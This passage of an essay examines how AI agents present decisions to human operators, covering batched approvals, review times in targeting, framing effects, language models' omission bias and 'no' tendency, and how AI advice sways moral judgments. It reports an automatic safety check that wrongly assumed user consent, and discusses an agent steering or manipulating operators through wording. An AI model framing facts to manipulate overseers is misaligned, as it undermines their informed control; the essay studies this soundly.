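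The drawback is that the objectionable item can go unnoticed among the other 19. A commander who approves a list of 40 barracks is making 40 decisions, each affecting different neighbours, and a school on the list looks like any other line of text. An approval can also be applied too broadly, and people who grant a broad permission may have no idea how much an agent will do under it. Anthropic found that when its automatic check missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for instance because the user had approved something similar before.

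Grouping works best when the decisions are alike in who bears the effect and whether anyone can undo it, as well as in the type of action. Twenty edits that a developer can reverse with one command belong together. But if the robots propose twenty repairs and one of the patients has refused the likely result, they could ask the surgeon to approve the other 19 together and consider that one separately. This relies on the robots to spot the exception.

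### Minimum viewing times

A system can also disable the approval button for a few seconds so that nobody can approve by reflex. Doing this on every request would be intolerable, because a 10-second wait on 300 requests takes 50 minutes, and operators would probably spend it looking at something else. In an emergency, the wait could do harm. The delay makes more sense for irreversible actions that are not urgent, where a few pauses a day would take little time and would also alert the operator that this request is different from the rest.

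A longer minimum review time is less impractical in targeting than the 86-second figure suggests. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, which 11 people could cover in one eight-hour shift each. An army that can fire 1,000 missiles and bombs in a day can assign 11 people to review targets, so a shortage of time per target is at least partly a result of decisions about staff and pace. But five minutes spent rereading an outdated entry would achieve nothing. The reviewer also needs a recent image to compare with the entry and the authority to take the target off the list.

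None of these measures limits the pace of the whole operation. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and explain itself publicly after grave civilian harm. According to Torpey, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. A pause then could have let reviewers look for other targets with equally old records before the next few hundred strikes. It would also have given Iranian forces time to move or fire back, and commanders would have had to weigh that against the chance of hitting another school.

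## How wording, order and numbers steer a choice

The way an agent presents accurate facts can change what an operator chooses, even when the operator has enough time to read them. The agent might describe the same outcome as lives saved or lives lost, leave out some facts, put one fact first, or use words that imply a moral judgment, such as "abandon". Checking the explanation for accuracy would not reveal any of this, because every statement in it could be true.

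### Equivalent descriptions

A framing effect occurs when describing the same options differently changes what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

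Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further life makes less difference than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives has a value of −√x. Then the two versions come out as follows:

- "Saved": the certain programme is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2.
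- "Die": the certain programme is worth −√400 = −20, and the gamble ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3.

The certain programme looks better in the first version and the gamble in the second. People tend to compare the outcomes with 600 deaths when they read "saved" and with no deaths when they read "die". The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and accounts for how people misweigh probabilities.

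The surgeon's robot has to choose a reference point too. It forecasts that 70 in 100 repairs would leave such a patient permanently dependent. Suppose also that 40 in 100 would die without a repair and that nobody dies from the repair itself. The robot could word each option as a gain or as a loss:

| Option | As a gain | As a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 30 in 100 patients stay independent | 70 in 100 patients become permanently dependent |
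| No repair | 60 in 100 patients survive | 40 in 100 patients die |

Both columns contain the same information, but the robot could take one figure from each. "With repair, 30 in 100 stay independent; without it, 40 in 100 die" makes the repair look attractive, and the opposite combination makes it look reckless. An engineer could produce the first message without meaning any harm, because it seems natural to report an operation's success rate and an untreated condition's death rate.

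The disease problem does not show how strongly any of these messages would affect a surgeon, or even whether a surgeon who read only the gains would repair more often than one who read only the losses. The students chose between a certain result and a gamble, but both of the surgeon's options are uncertain.

Splitting a forecast into stages can also change choices. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The researchers then described the same odds in two steps. There was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and if it did, one programme meant "a sure loss of 75 lives" and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. People tended to avoid the "sure" loss, although it was still 10% likely. A robot that reports "if the clot has spread, a repair will certainly cause dependence" could alarm a surgeon in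 the same way, even if the clot has probably not spread.

### Expertise and reflection

Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal among university staff and physicians as well as students. Later research gives little reason to think that training in moral reasoning protects people from it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first problem described how many people the programmes would save, and 79% did when it described how many would die. The figures for the others were 43% and 83%.

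Half of the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took much longer over the first framing problem (a median of 77 seconds, compared with 45), but the framing effect was no smaller. It also wasn't detectably smaller among philosophers who already knew about framing effects, or among the 13% who claimed expertise in them, though that last group was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

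Some psychologists doubt that people who switch are making a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report David Mandel's argument that "200 people will be saved" naturally means at least 200, and "400 people will die" at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should then have switched less, since they presumably knew the numbers were exact. A designer can still rule out the "at least" reading by stating both outcomes, as in "70 in 100 become dependent and 30 do not".

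These were hypothetical problems about strangers. Surgeons get feedback on their work that philosophers do not, but it is mostly about technique, not moral choices.

### Order and identified people

The order of two decisions can affect how people judge each of them. In the same experiment, participants rated ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Diverting the boxcar onto a track where it would kill one person averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first, and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it followed a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other participants. A surgeon working through a queue could also judge the same repair differently depending on which request came just before it, and changing the message about the repair would not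 prevent this.

The order of an explanation and the amount of detail it gives about each person both affect emphasis. A targeting system could report "about 30 civilians" or describe a particular teacher and her pupils. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave more when they read about an identified victim, a seven-year-old girl from Mali named Rokia, than when they read statistics about food shortages affecting millions.

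The evidence now looks much weaker. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, which records attempts to replicate that experiment, lists one, by Maier and colleagues (2024). In that replication, identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans and also found no support for the claim that a single identified victim attracts more help. An earlier review of 41 results put the effect for single victims at a tenth of a standard deviation. If that is right, a random person who reads about a named child has only about a 53% chance of giving more than a random person who reads statistics.

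So a name may not sway an operator. But the replications studied charitable giving, not decisions such as approving an airstrike or surgery, so they don't show that names are harmless. A better reason for caution is that the agent often has much more information about one person than another. The surgeon's robot has the patient's own words on record but may have only a line in a database about the relative who would provide care. If its message reflects those records, it gives the relative less space for a reason unrelated to how much the relative's interests matter.

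### Words that contain a verdict

Some words both describe an act and judge it. "Abandoning the repair" and "respecting the patient's refusal" could both refer to leaving the damage unrepaired. A surgeon who reads only one of these phrases receives a recommendation along with the description of the choice.

Some evidence suggests that labels affect choices. Tversky and Kahneman recount that representatives of the credit-card industry wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. In experiments on insurance, people accepted a sure loss more readily when researchers called it a premium. But these labels changed what people treated as the normal price or an ordinary expense, and none of them is a moral word. In the study of corporate intelligence gatherers that Jordan described, words such as "integrity" made no significant difference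 to whether people noticed an ethical issue. The case against loaded words therefore depends more on fairness than on any measured effect.

Always choosing the mildest word can also mislead. If a patient refused life in a certain state, writing that "the patient expressed a preference against dependence" makes a decision sound like a taste. Language models may be prone to this kind of softening. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote about whether money buys happiness. Heavy use of AI raised the proportion of essays that took no side by 68.9%. An agent that softened a patient's statement in this way would weaken the fact the surgeon most needs.

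It seems better to use words that people on both sides of the decision could accept as accurate. "Override" is acceptable because a surgeon who thinks the repair is justified can still agree that it would override the patient's decision. But a surgeon who leaves the damage alone out of respect for the patient would deny having abandoned anyone, so "abandon" doesn't meet this standard.

### When a language model writes the explanation

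Designers can check a fixed message once, but an agent built on a language model writes a new one for every case. The model's own tendencies could affect the content and wording of each message.

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, regardless of the consequences. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found more of it in GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 than in people. The models, which newer ones have since overtaken, answered the same 13 moral dilemmas as 285 people from a representative American sample. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did and also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives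 the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Such a model says no when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether they should stay on it.

The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Llama 3.1 showed them only after this training. People who rate a chatbot's answers one at a time cannot see when two of them contradict each other.

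Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend could end the suffering of a badly injured deer. In one version the friend waits for an instruction, and in the other the friend will go ahead unless someone objects. A model that advises doing nothing both times lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, so its advice cannot be based on a view about what should happen to the deer. The most biased model showed this omission bias in 55% of pairs and the least biased, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in 6%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also advised intervening in both versions of 23% of pairs, which is just as inconsistent. Asking models to consider moral principles before they answered reduced omission bias, though it sometimes led them to advise intervening in both versions more often.

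These rates probably overstate the problem for an ordinary decision. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed, which raised the average rate to about 30%, compared with 17% for a random sample of all the scenarios. "No" always meant doing nothing, so a model that simply tends to answer no would look biased towards omission. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family (11% against 49% for Llama 3.1), which suggests the strongest current models may do better still.

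All of this concerns what models recommend. A model that leans towards inaction might also list more risks of acting when it only has to explain the options, but neither experiment tested that. Maier told Dolan that the team had not examined how users react either. The deer example does suggest that an interface designer should decide what happens when the surgeon does nothing. Doing nothing leaves the damage alone if the robot asks "Start the repair?", but leads to a repair if the robot announces that one will start in 20 seconds unless the surgeon objects. In the second case, any reluctance to intervene, in the surgeon or in the model, favours the repair.

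Models also differ in how they respond to identified victims. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, had 16 models divide a hypothetical $5 budget after reading about either an identified victim or a group described by statistics. On average they favoured the identified victim by 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the figure from the review of human studies. Individual models ranged from 1.56 in favour of the identified victim to 0.85 against, with the models built for step-by-step reasoning at the lower end. If these preferences carry over to explanations, a hospital that replaced one model with another could change whose story the messages emphasise without changing any facts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements are highly sensitive to prompt changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2"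 as "(A)" and "(B)".

Research on summaries gives more direct evidence about explanations. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. When another model classified the tone of each text, about 22% of the summaries differed from the original. Most of these changes were between neutral and either positive or negative. Complete reversals made up no more than about 2% in either direction. About 6% of summaries gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of a text than to its middle. The models were small or old even in 2025, so newer ones may be more faithful. But a summary that gives too much weight to the beginning would misrepresent a patient who at first hopes for every possible treatment and later refuses some.

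Alessa and colleagues assumed that a change of tone would affect readers. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this on 278 people who considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, in either order. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

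Opinions moved in the direction of the summary, and moved further when it came before the reviews. Based on the coefficients Wang and colleagues report, a negative summary lowered the average participant's opinion by about 1.5 points when read before the reviews and 0.6 when read after them. A positive summary raised it by only 0.3 when read before and 0.2 when read after. Negative summaries may have had a larger effect partly because the sellers' descriptions had already made a good impression, which left opinions more room to fall. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes affected them more. Asking surgeons whether a message had influenced them would therefore not settle whether it had.

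Choosing a camera for a friend and choosing an operation for a patient both involve deciding for someone else based on a machine's summary of what other people wrote, though the two decisions are very different.

### Whether any description is neutral

Van der Waa and colleagues called for research into what an unbiased explanation requires. A sceptic could reply that no explanation is unbiased:

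1. Every explanation leaves some facts out and presents the others in some order and some words.
2. Deciding what to leave out, what to put first and what to call things takes a view of what matters.
3. A view of what matters reflects someone's values.
4. What operators read affects what they choose.
5. So every explanation steers the operator by someone's values.

The first premise is hard to deny. Even if the surgeon received the patient's entire record, someone would have decided what to record, and the surgeon would have to start reading somewhere.

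The second premise has exceptions. An agent could order the options alphabetically or by coin toss, without judging what matters in the case, and the order would still affect some operators. A designer could therefore remove every value judgement from the selection and still steer some operators.

The third premise is true, but a selection can depend on values without taking a side in the decision at hand. Including a patient's refusal in the message reflects the view that refusals matter. The patient, the hospital and most surgeons share that view, including surgeons who would still do the repair.

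The fourth premise holds for only some operators. The share of philosophers who chose the gamble differed by 47 percentage points between the two wordings, so the wording could sway at least 47% of them, but up to 53% might have chosen the same way in either version. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that almost any explanation could steer some operators.

To "steer" someone implies moving them away from the choice they would otherwise have made. If no neutral description exists, there is no such choice, and we can say only that one message makes a repair more likely than another. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints in a mountain range, from which different peaks look taller. They add that preferences have no standard comparable to a mountain's true height. So when a surgeon's choice changes with the wording, this shows that the choice was not settled, but not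 which version was right.

Some descriptions are still better than others. A message that gives the surgeon both the 30 and the 70 still reflects a decision about what to count, but it is fairer than one that gives only the 30, because the surgeon can see the repair as both a chance of independence and a risk of dependence. Tversky and Kahneman call adopting a frame "an ethically significant act" when it changes how people experience the results. The reason to agree with them is more pressing in an operation, because the patient has to live with a choice the surgeon makes after reading the message.

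### Steering without manipulation

A robot can steer a surgeon's choice through what it mentions and what it puts first, and this is not always objectionable. Withholding a patient's criminal record may change what the surgeon does, but few people would object. Putting the patient's refusal first steers the surgeon away from an instinctive repair, which is much of the reason for giving an explanation at all.

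One test for manipulation is whether the people concerned could know how and why the agent selected its material and still accept its influence. A robot could openly tell a surgeon, "The refusal comes first because you may be about to act against it," but not, "The repair appears as a gain because surgeons then approve more repairs." Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame, so a manufacturer who exploits framing is using an influence that the surgeon would reject. The patient must also be able to accept the influence, because the surgeon is choosing on the patient's behalf.

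The test is whether people would accept the influence, not whether knowing about it would make it disappear. Philosophers who knew about framing effects were still influenced by them, so a notice that "the wording of this message may affect your decision" would not make a slanted message acceptable.

Whether a biased message is manipulative also depends on intention. An engineer who mixes gains and losses by accident has biased the message but has not manipulated anyone, although the effect on the patient is the same. If the engineer later finds the bias and keeps it because approvals have risen, the bias is no longer accidental.

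Emotional material is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital finds that surgeons often override refusals, so it has the robot play a short video of the patient explaining their refusal. The video is moving, but it also shows how firm the patient was, which a line of text might not. Playing it seems acceptable if the robot would also play a recording in which the patient expressed doubts. If the robot instead shows a photograph of the patient's grandchildren to encourage a repair, the surgeon learns nothing from it about what the patient decided.

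### What might help

The philosophers' results suggest that warning operators about these effects, though easy, would achieve little, and it could even do harm. Small and colleagues found that teaching people about the difference between identified and statistical victims made them give less to identified victims without giving more to statistical ones. That result also needs caution, because the underlying effect later failed to replicate.

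Showing both frames has somewhat better support. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, participants' answers to a problem were closer to an even split when they had just answered a similar problem in the opposite frame. Each wording may have partly cancelled the other's influence, or participants may have wanted to stay consistent with their previous answer, in which case the first frame was still affecting them. Participants saw the frames one after another in different stories, so the experiment did not test two descriptions of one decision side by side.

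A second description helps most when it reveals that one option is simply better. Tversky and Kahneman had people make two choices about money, and 73% picked a pair of options that was worse in every respect than another available pair, which only 3% picked. When the researchers added up the amounts, everyone chose the better pair. Neither the disease problem nor the surgeon's has an option that is simply better. Giving both descriptions would still take only a few more words ("70 in 100 become dependent, 30 do not; without repair 40 die, 60 survive"), so it seems worth doing except when every second counts.

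Fixed templates stop an agent from changing its emphasis from case to case, and a hospital can inspect them beforehand. One of the more successful methods Alessa and colleagues tried divides a text into three parts and gives each about a third of the summary. This prevents a model from neglecting the end of a patient's statement, but it also gives a refusal no more room than an equally long passage about hospital food. Another of their methods makes words with negative associations less likely to appear. That could be sensible for product reviews, but it could be dangerous for a refusal, which is negative by nature.

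A template also repeats its bias in every operation. Designers could have the robot randomise the order of the options, so that over thousands of patients the order favours neither option. But the surgeon's choice might then depend partly on chance, which is hard to defend to the individual patient. It seems better to keep one order that doctors and patients have agreed on and can criticise.

The robot should state both the starting risk and the new one, because "This technique doubles the risk" could mean a rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, or from 35 in 100 to 70 in 100. Likewise, the 68.9% increase in neutral essays could mean a rise from 10% of essays to 17%, or from 50% to 84%. Framing can still affect choices when the numbers are absolute, as it did in the disease problem. People can also turn absolute numbers back into relative ones. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they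 would drive 20 minutes to save $5, 68% said they would for a $15 calculator, but only 29% for a $125 one.

Letting the operator ask for information before the agent offers any would keep the agent from setting the frame. But the surgeon can't ask about a refusal they have never heard of, and the wording of a question can also frame the answer. The models Cheung and colleagues tested could reverse their recommendation when someone rephrased the question. If requests for information have a similar effect, a surgeon who asks "What are the dangers of stopping now?" and one who asks "What are the dangers of going on?" may form opposite impressions of the same patient.

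Showing the original source before the machine's account of it is more promising. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the summary had less than half as much influence on opinions when people had already read the reviews, while the reviews had no less influence when they came second. The surgeon would therefore see the patient's own sentence first and the robot's forecast after it. This order would favor the patient's words, but they are also the best available evidence of what the patient decided. A long or rambling statement would need cutting, and the robot would again have to choose what to keep.

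Designers can also use a simulator to show groups of surgeons the same case with different wording or in a different order, then compare their choices. If the groups choose alike, the wording or order probably matters little for that decision. If they differ, the designers still have to choose a version, but they will know that their choice partly determines the surgeon's.

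## Whether the agent should say what it would choose

Designers still have to decide whether the robot should add an opinion, however carefully they word the facts. The robot informs the surgeon if it reports the patient's limit and the forecast for each option. It recommends if it adds, "I would leave the damage alone." It justifies the recommendation if it continues, "because a repair would probably breach the patient's limit."

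The plain report gives the surgeon the patient's limit to weigh against the risk of death. If the robot instead uses the limit to justify a choice, the surgeon may only check whether the reason sounds good, and the risk of death may not come up because it supports the other side. Informing and recommending aren't always easy to separate, though. If the robot speaks only when it detects a conflict, the surgeon may take any message as an objection to the repair.

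### How far people follow moral advice

The main reason to withhold a verdict is that people tend to adopt it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received answers both for and against. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley. In one version, the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among participants who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% judged it right to push the stranger if the advice supported the sacrifice, and 25% if it opposed it.

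Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made without it still differed according to the advice they had read, so they had failed to discount it. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 people who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. The others had probably paid less attention, so the effect on people in general may be smaller.

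In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for its influence on moral judgments. They gave 1,269 people the bridge problem with advice, sometimes with the argument removed, and attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The table gives the share of participants who judged it right to push the stranger.

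| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

The argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant, so they welcome any way out of it and justify it later. If so, the appeal of advice has little to do with machines, although a chatbot makes advice much easier to get.

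Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They gave 165 people 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without influence. The second group heard an AI system's answer before giving their own, and the third heard its answer with a sentence or two of reasoning, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The fourth group answered on a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers. In 12 of the dilemmas, the AI system or the six people gave answers that went against generally accepted moral norms. A researcher simulated the AI system by playing recordings in a robotic voice.

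The researchers scored how far each participant's answers were from the expected ones, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI system that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the one that gave only answers. Participants conformed more to the human majority and to the AI that gave reasons than to the AI that gave only answers, and both differences were large (about 0.8 standard deviations). The difference between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons was not significant (p = 0.60).

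The paper makes two confusing statements about these results. One reports a significant difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons, but its figures match the comparison between the human majority and the AI alone. The other says that the expected answers came from the control group, which would make a low score a sign of independence. Presumably the paper means that the researchers chose answers that opposed the control group's.

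Venerina and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the AI with reasons as equivalent to a human majority. With about 40 people in each group, the true difference between the two could plausibly be as large as 0.4, which is more than the difference that adding reasons made. They also report conformity scores only for the three groups exposed to influence, so it isn't clear how much the AI alone affected anyone.

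Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI alone. The researchers infer that people who went along with the AI's reasoning had really changed their minds. That is plausible, since participants had no need to please a recording. But they wrote their answers at the time, so the experiment does not show whether the change lasted.

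The findings on giving reasons may conflict because participants received different numbers of verdicts. Those in the trolley experiments read one piece of advice. Those in the later experiment heard a series of strange answers, and some in the group without reasons told interviewers that the AI must be undertrained. Reasons may have kept the system credible for longer. This would be worrying in a hospital, because a surgeon who receives many bad recommendations should lose confidence in the robot.

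### Reasons that fit either verdict

In both experiments, a verdict could be persuasive even when the reasons given with it were not good. Another problem is that the same value can often support opposite choices. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used this to separate a verdict from the reasons for it. In one of its dilemmas, someone has to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. An adviser can appeal to care for the friend to recommend going, because being there shows care, or to recommend staying at home, because a lasting friendship does not require overextending oneself.

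The researchers measured the values of 121 people and showed each person three AI advisers for eight dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values seemed to favour and appealed to those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the third in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%.

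This suggests that people who ask for advice don't only want agreement. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire, and some participants may have preferred the other option from the start. They also measured which adviser people chose, not whether anyone reconsidered a decision. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

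A manufacturer could use the result to make its robots more persuasive. A robot that had identified saving lives as a surgeon's main concern could defend any recommendation as a way to save lives. Even the patient's values may support either choice. A patient who valued time with grandchildren might accept the risk of dependence for more years with them, or refuse it to avoid becoming a burden.

### Biased advice and plain descriptions

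Advice is most dangerous when its errors follow a pattern that can't be seen in any single case. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (2023), van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues had people work with an agent to allocate care in a simulated pandemic. The agent gave sound advice in one condition and biased advice in the other. The researchers concluded that people may not have enough control to correct an agent's bias, though they describe the study as exploratory. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis on the same question, reports a similar result with agents that gave no explanations.

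*Just Following AI Orders* compared recommendations with descriptions more directly. Clinicians and lay people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions were unbiased. When they received recommendations from a biased algorithm, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm only flagged a feature of the situation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

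This is good evidence for informing people without making a recommendation, at least if the agent may be biased. However, people who are less affected by a bad algorithm's flags might also make less use of a good algorithm's flags. The surgeon's robot has to convey a refusal that the surgeon would otherwise miss, so its message would fail if it changed nothing.

People can resist some bad advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, lay people decided how urgently symptoms needed care. A symptom-checking app that performed well made their decisions more accurate, but ChatGPT did not. They often ignored incorrect recommendations, especially ChatGPT's. Recognising advice that seems wrong for one set of symptoms may be easier than noticing that an agent slightly favours one group across many patients. If so, asking operators to catch individual errors will not protect patients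 from a systematic bias.

### Evidence for and against each option

An agent can withhold its verdict and still help an operator weigh the options. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces this idea with two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose to do, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and only three chose Bluster.

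Miller thinks most explainable AI works like Bluster. Even when asked "why not the other option?", it usually explains only what is wrong with that option. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which narrows the options to those worth considering and gives the evidence for and against each one. In his example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma learns that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change in colour count against it. The doctor can examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

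If the surgeon proposed a repair, a robot built on this model would mention the refusal, the 70% risk and the chance of saving the patient's life. Unlike a robot that only answers questions, it would raise the refusal without being asked about it. But a surgeon who acts on instinct may never propose the repair, so the robot still needs to announce the conflict without waiting for a proposal.

Miller recommends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. Systems that handle decisions at scale may do better with recommendations. He concedes that people might ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it will probably take more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

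Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with a measure called the weight of evidence:

W = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Here h is a hypothesis, x is a piece of evidence, and P(x | h) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The evidence supports the hypothesis if W is positive and counts against it if W is negative. Suppose a scan result appears in 60% of patients who become dependent after a repair and 20% of those who do not. Then W = log 3 ≈ 1.1, using natural logarithms, and the result triples the odds of dependence. If the risk was 70% beforehand, the odds rise from 7:3 to 7:1, a risk of about 88%.

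In the experiment, 302 lay people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction. When the AI was wrong, the first group gave the same answer as the AI in 74% of cases, and the second in 53%. When the AI was right, the first group gave a different answer in 18% of cases, and the second in 24%. The second group's confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better, and they took no longer.

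A third group saw only the evidence for the AI's preferred answer, without being told which answer that was. They agreed with its wrong predictions about as rarely as the second group did, but disagreed with 41% of its correct ones. Giving an operator only the reasons for a choice while hiding the choice itself therefore seems a poor compromise, since the operator has to guess which option they support.

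Evidence can mislead people as effectively as a recommendation can. In a smaller experiment where participants explained their answers, everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices of one house chose "medium" because the evidence for that price was entirely positive, but the correct answer was "high". A robot that withholds its opinion but presents one-sided evidence would probably have much the same effect as one that recommends an option.

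Some research suggests that people will look at evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim. Only three of the 208 participants opened neither. However, *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, found that people who trusted the AI more used the evidence less (r = −0.29), so the operators who most need to check an agent may be the least likely to do so.

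These tests all concern facts. The weight of evidence can measure how much a scan raises the risk of dependence, but there is no comparable figure for how much a patient's refusal raises the probability that a repair is wrong. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help determine how much the people affected would value an outcome. For moral decisions, the robot can still list considerations on each side, but it should keep them separate from the statistical evidence, because putting a score of 1.1 next to a refusal would make a judgement look like a measurement.

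### The case for stating a verdict

The house-price results also show how withholding a prediction can do harm when an agent is accurate. By design, the AI was wrong about half of the houses. Withholding its prediction reduced people's agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points, but also increased their departures from right ones by about 7. If those rates held for a better AI, the two effects would cancel out when it was right about 76% of the time. Above that level, withholding the prediction would do more harm than good. The real break-even point is probably lower, because people who depart from a wrong prediction may choose another wrong answer.

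People would rely on a better AI differently, so 76% is only a rough guide. But an agent that is right 95% of the time about whether a repair will hold should state its forecast plainly, because surgeons would lose more by ignoring it than by following it. A hospital can check these forecasts against patient outcomes, but it has no such check for moral verdicts, so it cannot show that the robot's verdicts are accurate enough for stating them to do more good than harm.

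Another problem with silence is that if the agent already favours an option, that preference can still shape its explanation. A robot that ranks survival above the patient's limit could say nothing about what it would choose and still mention the refusal last. A surgeon who knew that the robot favoured the repair could at least look for what it had played down.

Disclosure is only a partial remedy, because participants in the trolley experiments knew what the advice was and still couldn't discount it. A hospital could instead have the robot record the option it would choose without showing it to the surgeons. Inspectors could then check whether the robot's explanations tended to favour that option, and surgeons would not have to resist a recommendation during the operation.

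The strongest reason to speak is that the operator may be about to make a clear mistake. If a surgeon misreads the side of the body or confuses two patients, the robot should point out the error rather than give a balanced list of considerations. It should also say when an option breaches a recorded instruction. "This repair would probably breach the patient's limit" is a kind of verdict, but the surgeon can check it against the patient's words and still decide that the limit should not apply. People may also accept this role more readily. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI above humans for upholding existing moral rules.

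Van der Waa and colleagues report that three of the seven health professionals in the earlier triage study preferred the design in which the agent advised them as well as informing them. One of them valued the agent for its calculations and still felt able to make "the actual moral decision". But that agent also gave a verdict, which may have influenced this person despite their confidence, since many people in the trolley experiments wrongly thought they had been unaffected.

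### Warning people about biased advice

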